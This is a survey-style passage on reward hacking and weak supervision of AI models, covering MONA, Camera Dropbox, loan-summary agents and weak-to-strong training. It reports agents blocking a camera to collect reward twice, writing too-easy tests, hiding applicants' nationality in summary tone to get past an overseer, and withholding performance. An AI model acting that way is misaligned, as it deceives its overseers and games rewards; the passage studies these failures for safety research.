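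*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the developer would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, deals with hacks that take more than one step. For instance, an agent might first interfere with a sensor and later do something the sensor would have caught. An overseer who sees only the first step may find nothing wrong with it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

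r(s, a) + expected later rewards

so it can reinforce a useless first step that makes a large reward possible later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second term:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but the foresight in them has to come from the overseer. The agent gains nothing by setting up a future reward, though it can gain by making the current step look better than it is.

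One of the team's test environments is a programming task in two steps. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. A second model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the difficult cases. The agent then writes a program and earns reward for the share of its own tests that the program passes. It can cheat by writing tests that are correct but far too easy.

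The score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both earn 0.09 in the first step, and in the second step the agent's program passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones. Over both steps, the thorough tests earn 0.69 and the easy tests 1.09, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the easy ones. MONA trains the test-writing step on the 0.09 alone, which gives the agent no reason to make its tests easy.

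The team trained ten agents with each method. Those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward than the MONA agents, but their programs did worse on high-quality tests hidden from the agents. Both groups received the same scores for the same behaviour and tried the cheating strategy during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

This setting is quite artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the team left it something to learn by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. For example, in the second step, an agent could write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. The team recommends keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

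Another environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. If the agent blocks the camera with a box first, it can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports these results:

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA with ideal approval | MONA with learned approval |
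|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |

The first two columns come from data the DeepMind team released, so they confirm its published result but do not independently replicate it. The third is the best of Heath's own small runs, in which a trained approximation replaced the ideal approval.

### Lost score and lost capability

The defence of restricting a model in this way is that the score it loses by no longer exploiting a flawed reward was never useful capability. If a score is made up of points for doing the intended task and points for exploiting the reward, then

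score lost = intended performance lost + exploitation lost

and only the first term on the right is a loss of useful capability. In Camera Dropbox, an agent that blocks the camera collects roughly twice the reward of one that does as intended. Going by reward alone, MONA has made the agent about half as capable, when in fact it now does the intended task almost every time. In the programming environment, the first term is negative, because the restricted agents' programs improved while their reward fell.

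The third MONA environment separates the two terms most clearly. An agent summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application using only its summary. In the synthetic data, the applicant's finances predict the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it every time. Accuracy much above 70% must therefore come from using nationality.

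Farquhar and colleagues found that MONA agents scored about as well as possible without using nationality, while agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher. When the team changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply and the MONA agents' scores hardly changed. The ordinary agents had learned to hide nationality in the tone of their summaries. For an applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, an ordinary agent wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the application listed her as Welsh, and "very little disposable income" when it listed her as English.

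This example also shows that the defence depends on what the developer wants. Nationality did predict the rewarded decision, so the ordinary agents were more accurate by the standard they were trained on. A developer who cared only about matching the recorded decisions would call that extra accuracy capability. It counts as exploitation here only because the developer did not want nationality to affect the decision.

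This defence doesn't apply to the accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues gave up. Their tests compared final answers with known correct ones, so the 20 points were lost on problems that the model could have solved. Restricting the model reduced its useful capability, and the argument for doing so has to rest on the value of being able to check its work. There is some evidence for that value, since people's judgement of the correctness-only model worsened most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

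### Good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise

Farquhar and colleagues accept that an overseer who can't recognise a good plan will block it along with the bad ones. Their example is "Move 37", which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it.

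An overseer can judge a Go strategy they don't understand by whether it wins, because the rules determine the winner. If the reward is flawed, though, a strategy they don't understand could score well because it is brilliant or because it exploits the flaw, and they may be unable to tell which.

However, MONA doesn't limit an agent to its overseer's level. Suppose the overseer rates each possible move in a game by how often the overseer would win if it played the rest of the game after that move.

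| Move | Overseer plays on | A much stronger player plays on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 70% |
| C | 30% | 90% |

The overseer would have played A on its own, but the agent learns to play B, a better move than A. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with accurate approval of this kind, the agent earns at least as much reward on average as the overseer would. But the agent also learns to avoid C, which is the best move for a player strong enough to follow it up.

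The MONA experiments don't measure how much is lost in this way, because no environment contained a good plan that would have puzzled the overseer. The intended behaviour was to write thorough tests in one environment, ignore nationality in another and push one box into a hole in the third. MONA's high intended performance is therefore good evidence for the defence, but it is almost no evidence against the objection that good plans are lost when the overseer can't understand them.

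Tests with poorer approval come closer to the case of a weak supervisor. In Camera Dropbox, the team added random errors to the ideal approval. When the errors were large, an agent trained one step at a time did the task less reliably. Letting it count rewards from a few more steps ahead restored its performance without hacking, but counting too many led it to block the camera. A developer would have to find the range that works, which is difficult for someone who can't recognise the hack.

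Heath's learned approval came from two simple models, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking. Intended behaviour fell to 11.9%, as one would expect if the objection were right, but this is weak evidence because the run had only 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original work. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence for the defence too.

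The mathematics experiments offer stronger support for the objection. The reward there penalised correct solutions that the verifier doubted. The smallest verifier, which had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, did the most harm, producing a prover that was neither accurate nor legible. When asked for the age of someone's father, the prover rambled about "useful notations" and gave an answer in dollars. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all. A verifier as large as the prover didn't work either, because it failed to become harder to fool and the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Results varied little among verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute.

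An overseer could avoid blocking good plans by checking their results before approving them, but that can bring the hacking back. In the loan environment, the DeepMind team tried approving each summary according to the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this steered the copy towards the rewarded decision.

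Farquhar and colleagues describe several options between these extremes. The most cautious overseer approves only steps that would help if the overseer had to finish the task itself. A less restrictive overseer judges whether a step looks useful given that the agent will carry on, and Farquhar and colleagues expect this will often be the right choice. An overseer could also ask a team of experts or a prediction market. But traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without explaining how the agent would earn it.

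The agent could also explain each step before the overseer rates it. The overseer might then approve a good plan that it would never have thought of. But an explanation also gives the agent another way to mislead the overseer. Legibility training might reduce that danger because it prepares a verifier for persuasive but wrong arguments, but it needs problems with known answers.

In January 2025, the DeepMind team advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because reward hacking did limited damage and developers could usually detect and correct it. The team made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. An agent trained against an imperfect monitor may learn to evade it, which the team compares to using a weak antibiotic that leaves resistant bacteria alive.

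### Lifting the restriction

A developer could limit a model temporarily, first training it on a weak supervisor's output to establish the desired behaviour and then removing the limit so that the model can use its full ability. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) studied models that withhold performance. It found that when the supervisor was much weaker than the model, training on weak demonstrations alone was not enough to recover the performance, but a further training stage recovered it.

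Once a restriction is lifted, the model's reward determines whether the good behaviour lasts. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only for correct final answers, and it stopped writing the legible solutions it had started with. Similarly, if an agent in Camera Dropbox is allowed to plan further ahead under the same flawed reward, it can again earn more reward by blocking the camera. Before lifting a restriction, the developer therefore needs either a better reward or a reliable way to notice when the model starts to exploit the old one.

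## How a weak supervisor becomes unreliable

Suppose an engineer labels structural plans as safe or unsafe and gets 70% of them right. A model trained on those labels could end up much better than the engineer or no better, depending on which plans the engineer mislabeled. The engineer could go wrong in at least five ways, possibly all at once.

| Kind of error | How the engineer might make it |
|---|---|
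| Random | Ticks the wrong box on some plans out of tiredness |
| Systematic and easy to learn | Calls every plan longer than 50 pages unsafe |
| Shared with the student | Relies on an outdated rule that the model also learned in pretraining |
| Caused by a change in inputs | Learned the job on steel buildings and now has to judge timber ones |
| Brought out by optimisation | Trusts neat drawings, so the model learns to draw neatly |

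### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Random errors mostly cancel out. Suppose a supervisor is right 60% of the time and its mistakes don't depend on the question's content. The majority label is right about 75% of the time among 11 similar questions with the same right answer, and about 98% of the time among 101. A student that treats similar questions alike follows the majority, so more labels make it more accurate. But it won't be very confident, because the training loss is lowest when it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6.

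If the errors follow a pattern, more labels help the student learn the pattern. A network can easily detect that a plan is long. A student that judges short plans correctly and calls every long one unsafe would fit the engineer's labels perfectly.

Burns and colleagues tested both extremes on a set of science questions. They trained simple linear classifiers on the numbers that a medium-sized model computes from each question. Each supervisor used only some of the numbers, while its student used all of them, so the student could always reproduce its supervisor by ignoring the rest. These students hardly improved on their supervisors and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right.

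The team then flipped some of the correct labels at random, until they were exactly as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on these became much more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the team added random errors to one supervisor's labels. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels, so it had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

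They also built artificial supervisors for the language datasets. Each had the same error rate as a real weak model, but the team chose which labels would be wrong:

- a random selection
- the longest texts
- the shortest texts
- the texts on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the texts on which the strong ceiling model was most confidently correct

Students' results varied widely even though their supervisors were equally accurate. Students began to copy errors on the longest texts much sooner than they copied a real weak model's errors.

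Burns and colleagues also tried adding random errors to the labels, which a developer might hope would hide a pattern. The students reproduced the weak labels less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

Real human errors probably fall between these extremes. The researchers warn that random errors are an easy case and very unlike the mistakes people would make when judging a more capable model.

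### Errors the student already makes

If a supervisor and its student both learned from web pages that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the supervisor's wrong label matches the student's own answer, so training can't correct the mistake. The confidence loss would strengthen it, because that loss gives weight to the student's own answers. Measuring misfit wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two models agree.

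Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models' mistakes overlap. Simply counting how often they agree doesn't work, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The measure, called CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

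similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as two unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. For example, a supervisor might get 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and an untrained student 70. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 42 questions and both are wrong on 12, so chance agreement is 54%.

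| | Unrelated errors | Similar errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which they agree | 54 | 80 |
| Similarity | 0 | 0.57 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 25 |
| Only the student right | 28 | 15 |
| Only the supervisor right | 18 | 5 |

At least one of the two models answers 88 questions correctly when their errors are unrelated, compared with 75 when their errors are similar. The supervisor is equally accurate in both columns, but in the second it is right on far fewer of the questions that the strong model gets wrong.

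This example treats every answer as a definite yes or no, but the full measure uses the models' probabilities. Observed agreement is then the chance that two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

The team paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI experiments. They measured similarity before training the student with the confidence loss. Students gained more on tasks where their errors differed more from the supervisor's, and the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85.

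That figure probably overstates how much similarity matters. Goel and colleagues measured each student's gain from its own accuracy before training, which averaged 75.1%. The supervisors were smaller, but they had already been fine-tuned for the tasks and averaged 79.2%. A student that only copied its supervisor would therefore have gained 4.1 points on average, with a PGR of 0. Gains should be larger wherever the supervisor started further ahead, regardless of how much the two models' errors overlapped. After the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation shrank to −0.35. The correlation also doesn't establish that similar errors cause smaller gains. Testing that would require making one model less like another without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

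After training, the students averaged 82.5%, compared with 86.3% for the ceiling models, which were the same models trained on correct labels. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the students were right 71.9% of the time. This fits the defenders' view that weak labels can draw out a strong model's existing abilities. But the students were also right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Some of that could be chance variation between two training runs. The rest suggests that the students learned something from the supervisors that the ceiling models hadn't learned from correct labels, and that the "strong ceiling" isn't a true upper limit. A student that was right whenever either the supervisor or the ceiling model was right would average 89.2%.

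Similarity between supervisor and student distorts ratings as well as labels. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A student trained on such ratings could earn reward for sharing its supervisor's mistakes.

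Using a more capable model as the supervisor might not solve this. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The comparison doesn't cover pairs with a large difference in ability, so it provides little evidence about a supervisor far weaker than its student. The closest evidence they cite on human supervisors is an earlier study of image classifiers, in which models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

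### When the inputs change

In the usual experiment, the supervisor learns a task from the same kind of data that it later labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) instead had supervisors label data unlike anything they had trained on. The researchers then trained the students on this data and tested them on more of it.

The researchers began with AlexNet as the supervisor and a DINO model as the student, the image models Burns and colleagues had used. On ordinary photographs, AlexNet was right 54.9% of the time and the student reached 66.8%. They then corrupted the photographs in 19 ways. For 11 of these, plain training left the student less accurate than AlexNet.

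They also used three image collections in which the change occurs naturally. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations, Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite images from different periods. The table gives accuracy in percent. RAVEN is the team's own method.

| Dataset | Supervisor | Student, plain training | Student, RAVEN | Strong ceiling |
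|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| FMoW | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |

With plain training, the student scored below its supervisor only on FMoW, by just half a point. But it recovered very little of the gap on any of the three datasets, with an average PGR of 1.8%. In a variation where the supervisors had each trained on different locations, hospitals or periods, plainly trained students averaged 46.3%, about a point below the supervisors.

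The effect was milder on text. Supervisors were trained on Amazon reviews and then labelled reviews by unfamiliar customers. Compared with labelling reviews by familiar customers, this lowered PGR from 31% to 11% for a Llama student and from 53% to 30% for a Qwen student, even though the students had more training examples. The students still beat their supervisors, as did students in a test closer to alignment, where a supervisor trained to judge helpfulness labelled comparisons about harmlessness.

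RAVEN uses several supervisors, usually three that differ only in their random starting points. They perform similarly on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data some do much better than others. The method tries to identify the better ones without correct answers:

1. The student trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree, and every supervisor has equal weight.
2. The student then trains on all the examples, using a weighted average of the supervisors' labels. Training alternates between adjusting the student and adjusting the weights, both to reduce the difference between the student's answers and the averaged labels.

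Suppose the student's loss is 0.4 against the first supervisor's labels, 0.6 against the second's and 0.9 against the third's. With equal weights, the combined loss is 0.63. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 reduce it to 0.51, so training shifts weight towards the supervisor whose labels the student already matches best. The first step is needed because an untrained student's agreement with a supervisor means little, and training could otherwise favour the supervisor that happened to match the student's initial guesses.

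In the image experiments, the supervisor with the most weight at the end of training was usually the most accurate one. But the rule measures agreement, not accuracy, so it would also favour a supervisor that shared a misconception with the student.

Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN beats alternative methods by over 30% on unfamiliar data, measured as relative improvement in PGR over the best competing method. On images, average PGR rose from 10.4% to 16.1%, a relative improvement of 55%, but accuracy rose only from 49.7% to 51.5%. The relative improvement in PGR was 57% for text classification and 33% for preferences. A 70-billion-parameter student answered 27.7% of medical examination questions correctly with RAVEN and 27.6% with plain training, far below the ceiling of 36.4%. RAVEN helps, but most of the loss from unfamiliar data remains.

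### A widening gap

The gap between supervisor and student can widen because the supervisor is worse or the student is better, and the experiments suggest that these two changes have different effects.

Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, changed only the supervisor. They trained AlexNet's final layer for different lengths of time to get better and worse versions, then had each version label photographs for the same student. PGR was high when the supervisor's accuracy was close to the student's ceiling of 74%, and fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. PGR was also lower with smaller supervisors on the OpenAI language and chess tasks.

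A lower PGR doesn't always mean that a student gained fewer points over its supervisor. If the ceiling is 80% and a supervisor at 70% produces a student at 75%, PGR is 0.5. If a supervisor at 50% produces a student at 60% with the same ceiling, PGR is only 0.33, although the student scores 10 points above its supervisor instead of 5. The student's final score matters more to a developer, and it is 15 points lower with the worse supervisor.

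Changing only the student gives less consistent results. Larger students had a higher PGR on the OpenAI language tasks, a lower PGR in chess, and about the same PGR on preferences.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports that students gain more when the gap between supervisor and student is smaller, and that larger students gain more. The evidence for the first claim is that a 7-billion-parameter student improved more when it learned from a model of its own size than from one with 1.5 billion parameters, which agrees with the image experiments. The second claim rests on comparing a 7-billion-parameter student taught by a 3-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter student taught by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both the supervisor and the student are larger in the first pair, so the better supervisor could explain the difference.

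These experiments show fairly clearly that making the supervisor worse does harm. But when people supervise AI models, the gap between them widens mainly because the models improve while the people stay much the same. The relevant comparison therefore keeps the supervisor fixed. There, the effect depends on the task, and the result for preferences is not very encouraging.

Liu and Alahi tried to improve the supervision by replacing the single supervisor with eight specialists, each trained on 125 of the 1,000 categories of photograph. For each picture, the student learns from the specialist whose answer is closest to its own current answer. Combined with a filter for doubtful labels, this improved PGR by more than 15%. Human expertise is also divided among specialists, but a student that misjudges what a picture shows may choose the wrong specialist.

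### Optimising against a weak supervisor's judgement

A reward model can pass an accuracy test and still be a bad guide for training. The test uses a fixed set of answers, while training changes which answers the reward model has to score.

Suppose one in 1,000 of an assistant's answers has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every good answer. Such a rare error barely affects the reward model's measured accuracy. If a developer generates 10 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 1% chance of keeping a flawed one. With 1,000 answers the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because each round makes high-scoring answers more likely in the next. After enough rounds, the assistant may mostly produce a kind of answer that the reward model rarely saw in its own training. The student causes this change in the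 supervisor's inputs, whereas the inputs to Jeon and colleagues' supervisors changed for other reasons.

Burns and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning against their weakly supervised reward models. Wen and colleagues found that such training raised human approval far more than correctness, which is one reason for concern.

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) included this step in small experiments with Llama models, reported in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*. They trained a supervisor on human preferences between pairs of responses, using either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The supervisor then relabelled a second set of pairs. They fine-tuned some students on the responses it preferred, and trained others with reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on its labels. They used a third set of pairs, with human labels, for testing.

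The researchers looked for cases in which a student is confidently wrong and its supervisor is unsure. They calculated each model's confidence from *d*, the average log probability per word fragment of the response people preferred, minus the same average for the rejected response:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

A confidence of 0.5 means the model assigns both responses equal probability. In the main analysis, a student is confidently wrong if its confidence is below 0.25, and a supervisor is unsure if its confidence is between 0.25 and 0.75. The table gives the share of all the student's errors in which the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor is unsure. An error with the student at 0.1 and the supervisor at 0.55 counts, but one with both at 0.1 doesn't, because both models are making the same confident mistake.

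| Dataset | Supervisor's training | Fine-tuned student | Student trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement learning | 0.6% | 45.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning | 2.3% | 16.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement learning | 4.0% | 7.3% |

In all four rows, the share is higher for the student trained by reinforcement learning. One would expect this if optimisation brings out errors that the supervisor has difficulty catching. But the figures are shares of each student's errors, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning increased the number of errors.

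Osooli and colleagues call the measure "blind-spot deception". That term is stronger than the evidence supports, because the calculation uses only probabilities and can't show that a student was trying to mislead anyone. The measure also defines "unsure" broadly. A supervisor counts as unsure unless it gives the word fragments of one response, on average, more than three times the probability of those in the other, so many supervisors with a clear preference would count as unsure.

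### Predicting confident mistakes

The same paper derives a limit on the student's risk, meaning its average squared error in rating responses:

student's risk ≤ (√supervisor's risk + √misfit)²

If the supervisor's risk is 0.04 and the misfit is 0.01, the student's risk could be as high as (0.2 + 0.1)², or 0.09. For the same figures, the misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues would guarantee a risk of no more than 0.03. Without that theorem's assumptions, a student that disagrees with its supervisor may be further from the truth than the supervisor is.

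To see which part of the disagreement goes with confident mistakes, Osooli and colleagues split misfit into four terms:

misfit = (difference in average rating)² + student's variance + supervisor's variance − 2 × covariance

Variance is how widely a model's ratings spread around their average, and covariance is how much the two models' ratings rise and fall together. The team estimated these terms from the confidence scores and compared them with the results in the table. The student's variance correlated most strongly with the confident mistakes, with a rank correlation of 0.929, compared with 0.833 for the limit on risk and 0.595 for covariance. The covariance result could easily be chance. When the researchers removed the extreme 45.7% result, the correlation for the student's variance was still 0.893.

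Osooli and colleagues suggest that a wide spread in a student's confidence could serve as an early warning. But part of the link follows from the definitions. A student whose confidence always stays close to 0.5 has low variance and can't be confidently wrong, so the two quantities would tend to rise together even if the supervisor played no part. The correlations, which the researchers describe as exploratory, also come from only eight combinations of dataset and training method, all with Llama models.

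The variance of the student's confidence doesn't fully explain these mistakes either. On HH-RLHF, the student with the highest variance and its supervisor were both trained by reinforcement learning, and 7.3% of the student's errors were confident mistakes where the supervisor was unsure. With a fine-tuned supervisor, the student's variance was lower, but such mistakes made up 16.2% of its errors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the supervisor trained by reinforcement learning gave the worse result. Neither way of training a supervisor was safer on both datasets, which suggests that the risk depends partly on where a particular supervisor is unsure.

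Osooli and colleagues build on a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, who reported that strong students may appear aligned in areas their weak supervisor understands but behave differently in areas it doesn't. A supervisor that checked only the cases it understood would miss the difference. Yang and colleagues proposed using intermediate models between supervisor and student to reduce the problem.

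## Whether unreliable supervision can be detected without correct answers

Researchers found the failures described so far by comparing students' answers with correct ones. A developer whose model surpasses every available supervisor lacks correct answers, at least for the hardest questions, and has only the questions, the supervisor's labels and any students trained on them. Li and Cai work out how much a developer can learn from these.

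### Two worlds with the same data

The gain from training on weak labels is the supervisor's error minus the student's. Write g for the supervisor's answer to a question, s for the student's and f for the correct one. With squared error, expanding the squares gives

gain = average of (g² − s²) − 2 × average of f × (g − s)

A developer can calculate the first average from the labels and the student's answers. The second requires correct answers only to find one number, which measures how much the correct answers rise and fall with the part of the labels that the student did not learn.

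In Li and Cai's example, questions differ in three unrelated features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The student can't perceive v, so with unlimited labels it learns everything in the supervisor's answers except the part that depends on v. The correct answers follow one of two rules.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.5u + v | −0.5u − v |
| Supervisor's answer | 2u + z + v | 2u + z + v |
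| Student's answer | 2u + z | 2u + z |
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

For example, when all three features are 1, the supervisor answers 4 and the student answers 3 in both worlds, but the correct answer is 1.5 in the first and −1.5 in the second. The first average in the formula is 6 − 5 = 1 in both worlds. The second, the average of f × v, is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second, so the gain is 1 − 2 = −1 in the first and 1 + 2 = 3 in the second.

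A procedure without access to correct answers must behave the same way in both worlds. If 70% of its runs report that training helps, it is wrong 70% of the time in the first world and 30% in the second. One of the two error rates is always at least 50%, so no such procedure can guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss. Collecting more unlabelled questions or training more students doesn't change this.

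The supervisor in this example is very poor, since always answering 0 would give an error of only 1.25, but the result doesn't depend on that. In another of Li and Cai's examples, each supervisor has learned from correct labels and does as well as possible with the one feature it perceives. Its error is 5 in both worlds, compared with 6 for always answering 0. Training on such a supervisor lowers error by about 0.17 in one world and raises it by 2.5 in the other. Even a developer who knew the supervisor's exact error couldn't tell which would happen.

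Averaging two supervisors' labels may still be a sensible option for the developer. The first example includes another supervisor, which answers −2u + z − v and has the opposite gains. A student trained on the averaged labels answers z. Its error is 2.25 in both worlds, lower than the better supervisor's.

Like Li and Cai's other results, the proof covers only students that respond linearly to their labels. For these students, training on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same mixture of the students trained on each set separately. Fine-tuning a whole language model doesn't work this way, except in an approximation that treats the network as linear near its starting point. Language models also usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared error.

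Different sets of correct answers are compatible with the same weak labels, and those labels produce the same student whichever set is true. This part of the argument doesn't depend on linearity, so it also applies to fine-tuned language models. The linear theory also shows exactly what information is missing and how many correct labels are needed to supply it.

### Correct labels as anchors

Li and Cai call correct labels used for this purpose *anchors*. In the first example, one error-free anchor is enough, because f × v is always positive in the first world and always negative in the second. If anchors contain random errors, the developer has to average over more of them. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many anchors, but the number doesn't depend on how complex the student's representation is.

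Anchors can also help a developer decide how much weight to give each of several supervisors. With m supervisors and n anchors, the student's expected error exceeds that of the best possible mixture by at most

B × (m − 1) ÷ n

where B is an upper limit on the average squared value of an anchor label. With five supervisors, 400 anchors and a B of 1, the excess is at most 0.01. The developer could train the student on the 400 anchors instead. In Li and Cai's model, weak labels are worth adding when there are few anchors relative to the complexity of the task and the supervisors together capture most of the correct answer. They tested their results only on synthetic data.

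Randomly chosen anchors can miss rare cases. If one structural plan in 1,000 is for an unusual type of building, 500 anchors have a 61% chance of including no such plans. Anchors must also be right on average. If the experts who provide them share a misconception, the procedure treats it as correct. Shared misconceptions are the more serious problem for tasks that people can't judge.

Assumptions can replace some or all of the anchors. If the student could represent the correct answers exactly, the second average in the formula would be zero and the gain would equal the misfit, as in the theorem of Charikar and colleagues. A weaker assumption is that the part of the correct answer the student can't represent has size at most ρ. The gain in the first example is then between 1 − 2ρ and 1 + 2ρ, so training must help if ρ is below 0.5. In both worlds ρ is actually 1, which allows any gain from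 −1 to 3. Unlabelled data can't show whether an assumption like this is true.

### Predicting which weak labels are right

*Trust Functions* describes a filter that uses the supervisor's internal state. As the supervisor finishes an answer, the method records the numbers in its last layer. A small separate network turns these numbers into a *trust score*, an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The procedure has four steps:

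1. The supervisor answers questions from a dataset with known answers, and the researchers mark each response right or wrong.
2. The small network learns to predict those marks from the supervisor's internal state.
3. The supervisor labels new questions, and the network scores each label.
4. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

For general knowledge, the network learned from a large multiple-choice exam and scored labels on five other question sets. For mathematics, it learned from one collection of problems and scored labels on a harder one. For chess, it learned from some puzzles and scored labels on others from the same source. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the larger students. "Unfiltered" means the same number of weak labels, selected without the filter.

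| Task and student | Supervisor | Before training | Unfiltered | Filtered | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The knowledge result is the strongest. Unfiltered weak labels raised the student's accuracy by less than one point, while filtered labels did almost as well as correct ones. PGR would have shown little of this difference (83% without the filter and 99% with it) because the student was already far better than its supervisor. The paper instead measures improvement over the untrained student, which gives 12% without the filter and 96% with it.

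In mathematics, the filter added only 0.6 points for this student, so most of the improvement didn't depend on identifying the right labels. The chess results depend heavily on the models used. The Qwen student did better with filtered labels than with correct ones, mainly because of which puzzles the filter selected. The student scored 43.6% when trained on those same puzzles with the dataset's correct moves, slightly less than with the supervisor's moves.

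Correct labels enter this method when the small network is trained. They can enter again when a developer decides how high a trust score must be. The paper suggests checking a small labelled sample from the new task and calculating an upper limit on the share of accepted labels that are wrong:

upper limit = share wrong in the sample + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

n is the number of accepted labels in the sample, and δ is the chance that the true share of wrong labels exceeds the limit. If 4% of 500 accepted labels are wrong and δ is 0.05, the limit is about 9.5%. The formula holds for a threshold chosen in advance, but trying many thresholds on the same sample weakens the guarantee. In the paper's test, a target of at most 10% wrong labels left 16.1% of the pool for training.

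The filter transferred well between datasets with the same kind of question and answer, but less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. According to the paper, the method can't be used where no correct answers exist.

### Asking whether the student already knows

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is high, they train the student on its own answer instead of the supervisor's.

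A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model first answered school science questions from ARC, and its responses were marked against the correct answers. The model then learned to predict from a question whether its response would be right. On the new task, it used its own answer whenever its estimated chance of being right was above 0.8. Otherwise it used the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The weak label had 90% of the weight, so a label of 0.3 would become 0.36 if the labels of similar questions averaged 0.9.

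The table shows accuracy with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor. For the middle column, the researchers trained the student to estimate its own knowledge but didn't use the estimates to choose labels.

| Task | Supervisor | Plain training | Estimates unused | Selective training | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 83.8 | 88.1 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
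| CosmosQA (common sense) | 79.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

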